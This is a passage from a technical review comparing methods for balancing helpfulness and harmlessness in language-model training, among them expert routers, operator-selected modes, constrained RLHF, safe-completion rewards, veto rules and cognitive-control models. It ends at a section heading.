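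The reward accounts for only part of the improvement. On SPA-VL, reinforcement learning without the preparatory stage scored 67.6% for helpfulness and 53.0% for harmlessness, while the preparatory stage without reinforcement learning scored higher on both, at 70.5% and 65.3%. The main comparisons also lack an obvious control, the same model trained with the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores at one fixed weight.

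### Separate experts and a router

Putting the selection in the model's weights separates the two behaviours as well as their rewards. If safety and helpfulness each have their own parameters, a training step for one doesn't change the parameters for the other. Any remaining conflict is in the router, which selects between the two sets of parameters.

Qi and colleagues built MidPO on this principle. They started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people compared responses separately for safety and helpfulness. Its training set has 73,907 examples. The safety expert saw only pairs in which one response was safe and the other unsafe. Each expert learned through a modified form of DPO:

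loss = −log σ(β·(Δ_w − Δ_l) − m)

Here Δ_w is the logarithm of how much more probable the preferred response has become since training began, and Δ_l is the same quantity for the rejected response. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO has no m and rewards a growing difference between Δ_w and Δ_l. Qi and colleagues set m to the difference between the two responses' scores from a reward model for the same aim, so that responses with clearly different scores must end up further apart. If the reward model disagreed with the human label, they set m to 0.

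The change made better specialists. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 risky questions, the helpfulness expert beat Alpaca-7B in 76.0% of comparisons, while a model trained for helpfulness with ordinary DPO beat it in 51.4%. Qi and colleagues then froze both experts and trained the router for about eight hours. The router is fairly large for a switch, adding 10.7% to the model's parameters. It also slows responses, which averaged 2.55 seconds on one test, compared with 2.06 for a Safe RLHF model.

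Unlike most work on context gates, the MidPO experiments include fixed blends. One, MODPO, adds a safety term with a constant weight to the DPO loss for helpfulness. Another keeps MidPO's two experts but fixes both shares at 0.5. A third comparison drops the experts and the router and trains one model with DPO on the pairs used to train the router. The table gives the share of Do-Not-Answer comparisons that each model won against Alpaca-7B, according to the reward models.

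| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety expert alone | 85.1% | 34.9% |
| Helpfulness expert alone | 63.1% | 76.0% |
| MODPO, constant safety weight | 65.7% | 55.6% |
| Safe RLHF | 85.0% | 52.7% |
| Both experts, shares fixed at 0.5 | 69.5% | 56.7% |
| One DPO model on the router's pairs | 84.7% | 67.5% |
| Both experts with the router | 88.7% | 70.3% |

The routed model was slightly safer than the safety expert and kept most of the helpfulness expert's advantage. Combining the experts in fixed shares did much worse on both safety and helpfulness. On a dataset with both safe and unsafe questions, the router gave the safety expert more weight on the unsafe ones.

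But fixing the shares at 0.5 is a weak form of blend. It halves the effect of experts that were trained at full strength, whereas the router can raise both shares to nearly 1. Qi and colleagues tried no other fixed values. The single DPO model is a more informative comparison, and it came within about 4 points of the routed model on safety and 3 on helpfulness. Its training pairs followed an output-based rule that preferred the more helpful response only if it was safe enough. Most of MidPO's advantage over MODPO may therefore come from those pairs, with routing adding a smaller gain.

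MidPO's lead also depends on the judge. The reward models that graded these answers were also used to set the margins in the experts' training, which could favour MidPO. With GPT-4o judging the same questions, MidPO's lead over Safe RLHF on safety shrank from 3.7 points to 1.7, though its lead on helpfulness was still 8 points. Qi and colleagues report a study with eight human judges, but its six win rates match DeepSeek-V3's to one decimal place, even though those come from a different dataset. That looks like an error in one of the tables, so the human results can't be counted as independent support. Two of the three test sets contain only risky prompts, so over-refusal on harmless ones is largely untested.

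Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, propose SafeMoE, which uses a router and up to 18 experts but has no safety expert. Each expert is trained only on unsafe responses from one category of PKU-SafeRLHF, such as cybercrime or animal abuse. They argue that unsafe responses contain the detailed subject knowledge a model needs to say something useful instead of flatly refusing. Unsafe text is also plentiful, while replies that are both safe and informative are expensive. When they asked GPT-4 for such replies, it gave blanket refusals about 75% of the time, so they had to keep sampling.

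They collected 800 safe replies in this way, 200 for each of four categories, and used them to train only the router, keeping the experts frozen. At every layer and for every token, the router scores the experts, keeps the top two and adds a weighted mixture of their outputs to the original model's. Because the router can only choose and weight experts, it has little room to store facts. It is trained with the same objective on every prompt, which is to imitate the safe replies. Unlike MidPO, which selects between objectives, SafeMoE therefore selects between bodies of knowledge.

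It is not clear why a mixture of harmful experts should produce safe text. The best evidence comes from a test that allowed only one expert at a time. When the router could select a new expert for each token, 84% of responses were safe. When it had to select one expert based on the end of the prompt and keep it for the whole response, the output became unsafe. The safe behaviour seems to depend on changing the mixture during the response, which a gate that uses only the prompt cannot do.

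With Mistral-7B as the base model, the 18-expert version of SafeMoE raised the share of safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF from 17.4% to 90.8%, and their average informativeness from 5.6 to 8.1 out of 10, with GPT-4o as the judge. The base model had little safety training, so safety-trained models are a fairer comparison. RealSafe-R1 reached 74.6% and 7.8, while Oyster-I, with 14 billion parameters, almost tied at 90.6% and 8.1. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, SafeMoE scored 97.2% to Oyster-I's 80.5%. SafeMoE refused only 1.9% of a set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. Despite the separation, its scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics fell.

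Hashemzadeh and colleagues also varied the experts while keeping the same 800 replies for the router. Experts trained to refuse refused almost everything and scored around 5 for informativeness. Experts trained on medicine, finance and similar subjects scored only about 2, though their subjects didn't match the harm categories. Experts trained on 8,000 safe replies scored 8.2 and were about as safe as those trained on unsafe data, or safer. Unsafe data is thus a cheap substitute for good data, but it leaves harmful knowledge in the weights. With random, frozen experts, 80.5% of responses still counted as safe, but informativeness fell to 1.1. A safety rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a gate works, because nonsensical responses also count as safe.

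None of these comparisons includes a fixed blend of two rewards. The closest is a single adapter, a small set of add-on weights like the experts, trained on the safe and unsafe responses together. Only 9.5% of its responses were safe. This is weak evidence against mixing, because the training data had more than 10,000 unsafe responses in each category and only 800 safe ones in all. A single model that imitates such a mixture will mostly imitate the unsafe part. The experiment did not include the natural remedy of giving the safe responses more weight.

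### Modes chosen by the operator

Every gate described so far has to infer the context from the prompt, much as refusal training requires the model to infer the user's intent. When an operator's instruction selects the mode, the model doesn't have to make that inference, and the main question is whether it reliably follows the instruction. Si and colleagues tested this with their three modes, using a random string in the system prompt to select a safe and constructive reply, an unfiltered one or a refusal.

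The base model, Qwen3-8B, generated its own training data. For each of 10,977 English prompts, it produced all three kinds of reply at once under a written set of safety rules. Another 16,521 prompts produced a Chinese set. General conversations, 39,792 in English and 20,000 in Chinese, kept the model fluent. Training used ordinary imitation, without a reward model or a special loss.

Si and colleagues scored a reply 0 if it was unsafe, 1 if it refused and 2 if it was safe and constructive, then converted the average to a 0–100 scale. A model that always refused would therefore score 50. The table gives averages over five English test sets.

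| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the starting model | 78.3 |
| Trained on constructive replies written alone | 77.6 |
| Trained on constructive replies written alongside the other two kinds | 93.0 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 97.6 |
| All three modes, constructive string active | 97.6 |

The biggest improvement, from 77.6 to 93.0, came from better training data, not from switching. Constructive replies were much better for training when the model had written them in contrast to an unfiltered reply and a refusal. Adding the other two modes, each under its own string, then raised the score to 97.6, so learning to write harmful replies in one mode did not make the constructive mode less safe in these tests.

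The DPO version, which has no switch, tied with the three-mode model in English and trailed it by 92.8 to 95.0 in Chinese. It learned one ranking for every prompt, with constructive replies above refusals and refusals above unfiltered replies. The baselines include no weighted blend of helpfulness and safety scores, but this fixed ranking is a reasonable stand-in. On this evidence, switchable modes mainly offer control after training and a simpler training process, with little or no gain in safety.

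The strings controlled the model's replies well but unevenly. With the constructive string, 95.8% of replies were safe and constructive. With the refusal string, 88.6% were refusals, and nearly all the rest were safe replies. The unfiltered string produced unsafe replies only 67.8% of the time. Part of that shortfall is expected, because one test set contains many innocent questions that have no unsafe answer. But the rate was 71% even on that set's unsafe prompts, so an operator who relies on this mode to generate attacks for testing would miss some.

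Si and colleagues then tried wrong and missing strings on a version of the model that had learned both languages. The English score fell from 97.5 to 90.8 with a random string and to 94.0 with no system prompt. Both scores are well above the starting model's 78.3, so a missing or mistyped string mostly leaves the model in a safe mode. The score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell further, from 96.0 to 84.8 with a random string.

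The bilingual model also had a second switch that selected between safety rules written for the United States and rules based on Chinese regulations. It scored 97.5 in English and 95.1 in Chinese, compared with 97.6 and 95.0 for models that had learned one language and one set of rules. This is useful evidence for separation because two sets of norms shared one network without measurable damage to either, although the language of the prompt probably made them easy to tell apart. PACT, a 2026 method, arranges safety policies in a hierarchy that determines which one takes precedence when two conflict.

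Access to a model can also act as a gate. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

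## The case for judging the output instead of the context

A gate that takes only the prompt as input has to infer what the user will do with the answer, and two people can type the same prompt for opposite reasons. Judging the response avoids much of this inference because a scorer can check whether the text contains a working recipe, a general explanation or nothing an attacker could use.

A fixed blend also scores the response, but it lets enough helpfulness offset harm. Supporters of output-based objectives think some harms should never be offset this way. Instructions for poisoning a reservoir, for example, do not become acceptable because they are complete and well organised. This principle is hard to turn into a reward that a training algorithm can maximise, and an influential early method enforced it only for the average response.

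### A limit on average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked workers to label each response safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The workers then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, but on only 62% when a single ranking had to cover both.

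From these judgements, a reward model learned to give each response a helpfulness score R, and a cost model learned to give it a harm score C. Because the cost model learned from the labels as well as the rankings, its zero has a meaning: unsafe responses should score above it and safe ones below. Ideally, training would maximise R while keeping C at or below zero for every response to every prompt. Dai and colleagues thought this too difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

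maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

A larger d demands a lower average cost. Training handles the limit with a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

min over π, max over λ of −E[R(x, y)] + λ·(E[C(x, y)] + d)

While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm counts for more in the next updates. When the average drops below it, λ falls and training shifts back towards helpfulness. This is still a blend at any given moment, because every response is scored as R − λC, with the same λ for all prompts. Unlike in a blend with a fixed weight, the developer chooses an acceptable level of harm and the weight is set during training.

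To test whether this matters, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. If the two scores have similar scales, helpfulness gets 99% of the total weight at the lowest setting and 1% at the highest. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but smaller improvements than Safe RLHF.

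In theory, a fixed weight could have matched the adjustable multiplier, λ. When the objective includes a KL penalty, the best policy under an average limit is also the best policy for a fixed blend whose weight is the value at which λ settles. The experiment included no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so an untested weight might have closed the gap. With the adjustable multiplier, the developer doesn't have to search for that weight, and changing the weight as the model improves may also help.

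Human labelers judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation set harmful before Safe RLHF, and 2.5% after three rounds of it. The second and third rounds added new attack prompts. Alpaca-7B began with little safety training, so it had a lot of room to improve.

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses make up for dangerous ones. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this safety compensation, and reports that about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe late in Safe RLHF training. The paper's method, RePO, replaces each response's cost C with max(C, 0), so safe responses count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones. The same ten responses then average 0.8 and break the limit. With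 RePO, only a few responses per batch were still unsafe at the end of training.

Other researchers have kept the average but tried to make it more dependable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version that should meet it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

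### A fixed penalty and absolute safety labels

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, kept the average limit but replaced both the cost model and the adjustable multiplier. They object that when the original cost model ranks two harmless responses, it pushes one towards the unsafe side. A set of k responses has k safety labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so the rankings can outweigh the labels as k grows. In their worked example, five responses are enough to give a safe answer a positive cost. But the example leaves out comparisons with clearly unsafe responses, which would lower that cost.

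The new cost model learns only from labels of safe or unsafe. Pandit and colleagues trained a version of it on Safe RLHF's data and compared it with Safe RLHF's original cost model on the same 1,000 responses. The original caught all 534 unsafe responses but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new model missed 8 unsafe responses and flagged 22 safe ones. The original's overall accuracy was 58%, well below the 86% or so that Dai and colleagues had measured on their own test data, so part of the gap may come from a different model version or cut-off.

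The new training objective has a fixed λ:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − λ · max(E[C(x, y)] − d, 0)

Here d is the highest acceptable average cost. While the average is within this limit, the cost penalty is zero, so training optimizes only for helpfulness, apart from the usual KL penalty. Above the limit, the objective is a fixed blend of helpfulness and cost. The method therefore switches objectives based on measured harm rather than a guess about the prompt.

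The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a λ of at least R_max/ε ensures that the best policy exceeds the limit by no more than ε. The penalty for a larger violation would exceed R_max, the highest reward any policy can get. With R_max = 1 and ε = 0.05, λ must be at least 20. The theorem also allows negative rewards, but the proof would then require a λ twice as large. The guarantee covers only the average cost as the cost model measures it, so a single response can still be dangerous.

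Pandit and colleagues chose λ by experiment, without using R_max. With λ between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, remained unsafe. At λ = 30, all the responses scored as safe, but many harmless ones became much less helpful. With a fixed penalty, the developer therefore doesn't have to search for a changing multiplier but still has to tune λ.

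Their most useful experiment changed the two parts separately. Human judges then rated the responses of the four resulting models.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model alone raised safety by 11 points and the new objective alone raised it by 6, but together they raised it by almost 30. A strict penalty seems to work much better when the safety scores are accurate. The prompts came from the same curated collection as the new cost model's training data, so the comparison probably favours that model.

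Pandit and colleagues also applied the penalty to individual responses after training. They generated ten answers for each of 80 prompts and picked the one with the highest R − λ · max(C − d, 0). A human expert rated 73 of the selected answers both safe and helpful, compared with 44 when the ten answers came from a Safe RLHF model.

### Credit for help that depends on safety

OpenAI's safe-completion training judges each response separately from the start. The first of its two stages teaches the model by example. Each category of safety-related prompt, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, has its own written policy. Yuan and colleagues showed a reasoning model each prompt with its category's policy, recorded the model's reasoning and answer, and used another model to remove examples with unsafe answers. The model in training then learned to produce the same reasoning and answer from the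 prompt alone.

The examples teach three response modes. If the request is harmless, the model answers it directly. If the policy restricts the content but does not forbid it, the model gives a safe completion: high-level guidance without operational detail. If no part of the request is safe to fulfil, the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests constructive alternatives. The model must still choose among these modes from the prompt, so the first stage resembles a context gate with an added option between answering and refusing.

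OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old version had the model refuse if a request sought, or closely resembled, instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new version, the decision depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier. The model can therefore answer a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods. The one remaining rule about intent is that the model should refuse a user who clearly states a plan to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

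In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the reward for each response is the product h·s. The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a borderline response. The helpfulness score h also counts indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal. Both scorers see the prompt as well as the final answer, so they can still consider context. Yuan and colleagues used the method for both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5.

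When helpfulness is multiplied by safety, the extra helpfulness needed to offset a drop in safety depends on how safe the response already is. A less safe response scores higher only if its helpfulness is higher by a larger factor than its safety is lower. If safety drops from 0.9 to 0.8, helpfulness must rise by 12.5% to make up for it, but if safety drops from 0.2 to 0.1, helpfulness must double. In a fixed blend, a 0.1 drop in safety requires the same increase in helpfulness anywhere on the scale.

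### A controlled test against refusal training

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data. The setup was similar to that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One model received refusal training, as o3 had, and the other received safe-completion training.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious and marked each response safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy. It also rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 4, and the reported helpfulness averages include only safe responses.

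Safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts and left its safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on malicious ones. The last gain partly reflects the rating scale, which gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to a response that offers safety education and 3 to one with useful alternatives. A model can therefore gain a point or two by refusing more constructively. Helpfulness is also averaged only over safe responses, so the two models' scores come from different sets of answers.

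Human reviewers avoided that second problem by comparing the two models' answers directly. The comparisons covered 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, and three to five people assessed each one without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe or borderline safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained one 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer responses that reviewers called clearly unsafe.

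On 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless, the automatic grader rated the two models equally safe and scored the safe-completion model about half a point higher for helpfulness. Most high-risk questions about biology are dual-use, which makes them hard for a gate to handle.

The new method produced a few more unsafe responses to openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, plausibly because a model that tries to say something useful can give away information that a flat refusal would withhold. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, because the safe-completion model's unsafe responses tended to be less harmful across all three kinds of prompt. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the refusal and adding an explanation and constructive alternatives.

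GPT-5 Thinking also outperformed o3, the refusal-trained model that had answered one wording of the fireworks question and refused another. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Of its unsafe answers to biological-risk prompts, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 Thinking was more capable than o3 and had different training data, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method.

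That pair compares an intent gate with an output-based reward. Refusal training teaches the model to comply or refuse depending on whether the prompt seems harmful. Safe-completion training instead rewards the most helpful response within the policy. Neither model was trained on a weighted sum of h and s, so the experiment doesn't show whether their product works better than a linear blend. It also doesn't compare a gate with a blend, or test a soft gate that allows partial answers.

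A fixed blend might have produced much of the same gain. The safe-completion model learned from examples a response mode between full compliance and refusal, received graded safety scores and was rewarded for indirect help. A developer could use all three while training on a weighted sum. In the small comparison by Liang and colleagues, training on a product and training on a weighted sum gave identical scores for usefulness and harmlessness. A useful next experiment would replace the product in OpenAI's method with a weighted sum and keep everything else the same.

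### What the product selects

On prompt C, the dual-use example, the product works well. It scores the partial answer 0.54, the full answer 0.20 and the refusal 0.10, and the developer doesn't have to choose a weight. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, as before, the best policy gives the partial answer 96% of the time and the full answer 3% of the time, compared with 76% and 6% for a blend with w = 0.4.

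The product can also select the clumsier partial answer, with h = 0.6 and s = 0.5, which no fixed weight could. That answer scores 0.30, more than either the full answer or the refusal. Randomising between the full answer and the refusal doesn't help, because training multiplies the scores for each response before averaging, and any mixture of 0.20 and 0.10 averages less than 0.30. The product therefore avoids the mixture that gave some users a dangerous answer and others nothing useful.

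On prompt A, by contrast, the harmful answer has the higher product, 0.3 to 0.1. The safety scorer ranked the two responses correctly, but it gave the harmful one partial credit, and multiplying by 0.3 was too weak a penalty.

There are two ways to fix this. The safety scorer could give the harmful answer less than 0.1, as OpenAI's scale requires for a severe violation. Or the refusal could explain itself and offer a good alternative, which might raise its score to h = 0.4, above the harmful answer's 0.3. Credit for indirect help therefore makes the model safer as well as more pleasant to use, since a better fallback leaves less to gain from a harmful answer. But too much credit causes over-refusal. On the harmless prompt B, where the full answer and the hedged one already tie, any extra credit for hedging makes the model hedge.

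Comparisons usually determine only the gaps between scores, which is enough for a weighted sum but not for a product. For example, adding 0.2 to the safety scores of both the full and partial answers to prompt C raises their products by different amounts, because their helpfulness differs. To use a product, someone also has to decide what a safety score of zero means, either by grading responses against a written policy, as OpenAI does, or by labelling them safe or unsafe, as Pandit and colleagues do.

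Scoring errors in either direction then matter. A scorer that is too lenient towards harmful answers produces the failure on prompt A. One that marks most safe answers as unsafe, as the original Safe RLHF cost model did in Pandit and colleagues' test, would remove nearly all reward for useful answers and teach the model to refuse.

### When a large reward outbids the safeguard

Prompt A is a small example of a general problem that Balogh (2026) analyses mathematically in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. The title refers to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. Balogh simulates a world in which a small neural network can work on its own task or bring water to someone who is thirsty. Bringing water within two steps of a request earns a reward of 3, and missing that deadline counts as harm.

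One safeguard subtracts a penalty c from the value of a harmful action. Neglecting the person then becomes worthwhile once the reward for the network's own task exceeds 3 + c. Another, which Balogh calls a multiplicative gate, multiplies the value of a harmful action by a number g between 0 and 1. It works much like the safety score in OpenAI's product and, unlike a context gate, does not select an objective. The table shows the task reward above which each safeguard fails. The multiplier figures assume a single large prize and a reward of 1 per step for ordinary work.

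| Safeguard | Harm pays if the task reward exceeds |
|---|---|
| Penalty, c = 10 | 13 |
| Penalty, c = 1,000 | 1,003 |
| Multiplier, g = 0.5 | 36 |
| Multiplier, g = 0.01 | 3,391 |
| Multiplier, g = 0.000001 | about 34 million |
| Veto | no such reward exists |

The multiplier deters harm better when the reward rises for every step of work, because the rise also increases the future reward that the multiplier reduces after a harmful action. Even an unlimited rise then makes harm worthwhile only if g is above about 0.936. But a large enough single reward can make harm worthwhile at any g above zero.

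A veto, by contrast, first rules out unacceptable actions, and the network then uses the task reward only to choose among the rest. If no action is acceptable, the network must take the least harmful one. In effect, forbidden actions have a value of minus infinity, so raising their task reward cannot get them chosen. Balogh proves that no weaker treatment of forbidden actions gives the same protection if the permitted actions keep their original values and those values can be any real numbers.

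Language-model training usually avoids the worst case because its scores have upper and lower limits. If all values lie between −M and M, a penalty larger than 2M ranks every forbidden action below every permitted one. If helpfulness scores lie between 0 and 1, subtracting more than 1 from the score of any unsafe response is enough. Pandit and colleagues' theorem applies the same reasoning to averages. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models that search the web, uses a similar reward on its safety prompts. Unsafe answers receive a fixed penalty, and safe answers receive higher rewards if they are more helpful within the policy. It uses a separate reward for ordinary questions, so it combines this rule with a context gate.

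Ranking every unsafe response last does not stop the model from producing one. Suppose the harmful answer on prompt A earns −1 after a penalty of 2, and the refusal earns 0.1. If the starting model is equally likely to give either and β is 0.1, the best policy still gives the harmful answer about once in 60,000 attempts. Blocking it completely requires a check when the model responds, which is where Balogh puts the veto. In one experiment, three of five networks without a veto were still giving people poisoned water late in the test, even though they had learned to judge actions correctly, while none did with the veto. In another, raising the task reward from 2 to 60 caused no harm beyond what was unavoidable.

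These results depend on knowing which actions to forbid. Balogh supplies the definition of harm, and the strongest guarantees assume a correct model of each action's consequences and a complete description of the situation, which in this world takes only 27 categories. When Balogh allowed two people to ask for water at once, or limited the supply, the old categories permitted some harmful actions, and a veto based on them would not block those actions.

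A veto on outputs must also account for later consequences. When the water is poisoned and two steps remain, working on the task harms no one immediately but leaves too little time to replace the water and serve the request. A veto based only on immediate harm allowed 18 avoidable failures in 162 trials, while one that accounted for later steps allowed none. A safety scorer that evaluates one response at a time could similarly miss a conversation in which each answer is harmless but the answers together form dangerous instructions. Balogh did not test language models, and leaves open whether a large one can infer from ordinary text who needs what and what an action would lead to.

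## What models of cognitive control predict

A person with two aims can pursue both at once or alternate between them, and each approach has drawbacks. Psychologists have studied these drawbacks using small neural networks, often with only two tasks, and have checked some of the results on people. Their models suggest where a fixed blend, a context gate and an output-based objective should each fail, though results from such simple networks may not carry over to language models.

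### Control as a bias

Cognitive control is the ability to steer thought and action towards a current goal, against habit if necessary. In the Stroop task, the classic laboratory example, a participant sees the word GREEN printed in red and has to name the colour of the print. Reading is such a strong habit that people are slower and make more mistakes than when the word RED is printed in red, but they usually say "red".

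*Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (Musslick and Cohen, 2021) describes control as a bias that one set of units in a neural network applies to another. For a word printed in colour, one pathway leads from the print colour to speech, and another leads from the written word to speech. Units that represent the goal of naming the colour add activity to the colour pathway, which wins the competition for the spoken response. The reading pathway stays in place and keeps competing, so the conflict still slows the response.

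Researchers measure cognitive stability, the ability to stay on a task despite distraction, by the extra time and errors that conflicting words cause. A smaller effect means greater stability. To measure flexibility, they have participants alternate between naming colours and reading words. The difference in performance between trials that follow a change of task and trials that repeat one is called the switch cost, and a smaller switch cost means greater flexibility.

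A context gate resembles these goal units because it strengthens one objective at the other's expense. A router such as MidPO's is the closest match because it acts on every response, whereas a gate in the reward acts only during training.

### Why related tasks take turns

People can walk and talk at the same time, but they can't work through a calculation while planning a grocery list. Musslick and Cohen attribute this limit to interference between tasks that need the same units to represent different things at once. An older explanation is that control depends on a central processor that handles one task at a time, but they find this hard to reconcile with a brain that combines hundreds of visual features in parallel.

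In *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Shaffer gave people one stream of words to hear and another to read. After a little practice, people could repeat the heard words aloud while typing the written ones. They could not type the heard words while reading the written ones aloud, even after extensive practice. Both versions used ears, eyes, voice and hands, so a shortage of any of these cannot explain the difference. But typing heard words requires turning sound into spelling, and reading aloud requires turning spelling into sound, so each task needed representations that the other was using.

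Brains and artificial networks share representations because sharing speeds up learning. Suppose a network can already name colours and read words aloud, and now has to learn to respond to a written word with the hand. It can learn this faster by connecting its existing word units to the hand response than by developing a second set of word units for this task alone. But if it reuses the existing units and then names a colour while responding to a word by hand, the active word units also feed the speech pathway, and its habit of reading aloud interferes with naming the colour. The two tasks have different inputs and outputs, but they interfere because each shares part of the network with a third task, reading aloud. Control prevents this interference by running one task at a time.

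Musslick and Cohen conclude that sharing representations between tasks speeds up learning but makes the tasks take turns. Repeated practice at doing two tasks together can later give each its own representations, which removes the need to take turns. The benefit of sharing also fits the gains that Wen and colleagues saw from training their helpfulness and harmlessness heads together.

Sharing does little damage until the tasks also conflict. Musslick and Cohen (2019), in *A Mechanistic Account of Constraints on Control-Dependent Processing*, trained networks on three tasks, A, B and C, each with its own inputs and outputs. They added two tasks that linked A and B. D mapped A's inputs to B's outputs, and E mapped B's inputs to A's outputs. The more the networks were trained on D and E, the worse they became at doing A and B at the same time. Training D and E 30% as much as the main tasks was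 enough to do harm. Performance on A and C together hardly changed, because no other task linked them.

In the same paper, networks did two tasks one after the other, with some activity persisting from each moment to the next. The second task took longer if it began soon after the first, and the delay was greater for A and B than for A and C. Doing tasks in turn therefore reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it, because activity left over from one task can still affect the next.

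### How firmly to hold a task

If old activity lingers, concentrating hard on one task may make it harder to leave. Musslick, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Constraints associated with cognitive control and the stability-flexibility dilemma*, explored this with a network that has one control unit for each of two tasks. On trial T, unit i receives the input

net_i(T) = w_ii·act_i(T − 1) + w_ij·act_j(T − 1) + I_i

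Here act is a unit's activity, j is the other unit, and I_i is 1 if the cue calls for task i and 0 otherwise. The weight w_ii is 1, so each unit sustains itself, and w_ij is −1, so each suppresses its rival. The model then averages this input with earlier inputs, giving the newest one 90% of the weight, and turns the average m into an activity between 0 and 1:

act_i(T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g·m_i(T)))

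The gain g sets the strength of control. At high gain, the current task's unit is almost fully on and the other is almost off.

The second part of the model chooses between two buttons. Each stimulus has two features, such as a colour and a shape, and each feature favours one of the buttons. S₁ and S₂ give the strength of that evidence, with a positive sign for one button and a negative sign for the other. The model accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, at an average rate of

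drift = (S₁ + S₂) + act₁·S₁ + act₂·S₂

The part in brackets is automatic processing, which control does not affect. When the two features favour different buttons equally strongly, the automatic parts cancel and the drift depends only on the difference between the two units' activities. This difference therefore measures how well the network resists distraction.

A calculation from these equations shows the trade-off. Suppose the network has settled on one task and the cue changes to the other. The table gives the new task's activity minus the old task's.

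| Trial after the change | g = 1 | g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00 | −0.49 |
| Second | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Third | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Once settled | 0.40 | 0.94 |

Once it has settled, the high-gain network gathers evidence against a distractor more than twice as fast as the low-gain network. But on the first trial after the task changes, it still favours the old task's answer, and the new task leads only from the third trial. In the low-gain network, the two tasks tie on the first trial and the new one leads from the second.

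Musslick and colleagues ran the full model at 30 gains from 0.1 to 3, changing the task from one block to the next half of the time. On average, each extra unit of gain cut the additional errors on conflicting trials by about 12 percentage points and raised the additional errors after a switch by about 10. The gain that gave the most correct answers overall fell by about 0.36 as the share of blocks with a new task rose from 10% to 90%. A network that must switch often therefore does better with a lower gain, which makes it hold each task less firmly.

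The network's state is like a ball in a landscape with two valleys, one for each task. Each valley is an attractor, a state that the network settles into from nearby states. Stronger control makes the valleys deeper and moves them further apart. Noise is then less likely to knock the ball out of a valley, but a new cue takes longer to move it to the other one.

Musslick, Bizyaeva and colleagues (2019), in *Stability-Flexibility Dilemma in Cognitive Control*, made this picture exact by letting the activity change continuously:

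d act_i/dt = −act_i + 1 / (1 + e^(−g·net_i))

Let x be half the difference between the two activities. With no cue for either task, the difference follows

dx/dt = −x + ½·tanh(g·x)

The function tanh is S-shaped and nearly equals its input when the input is small, so the right-hand side is about (g/2 − 1)·x when x is near zero. If g is below 2, any difference shrinks and the network returns to a state that favours neither task. If g is above 2, a small difference grows until it levels off, and the network stays on one task without any cue. When g is 3, the activities settle 0.86 apart.

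When a cue arrives with a strength of 0.8, changing task takes roughly 0.8g + 0.6 time units, where g is the gain. This is 1.4 units at a gain of 1 and 3.0 at a gain of 3.

### What people do

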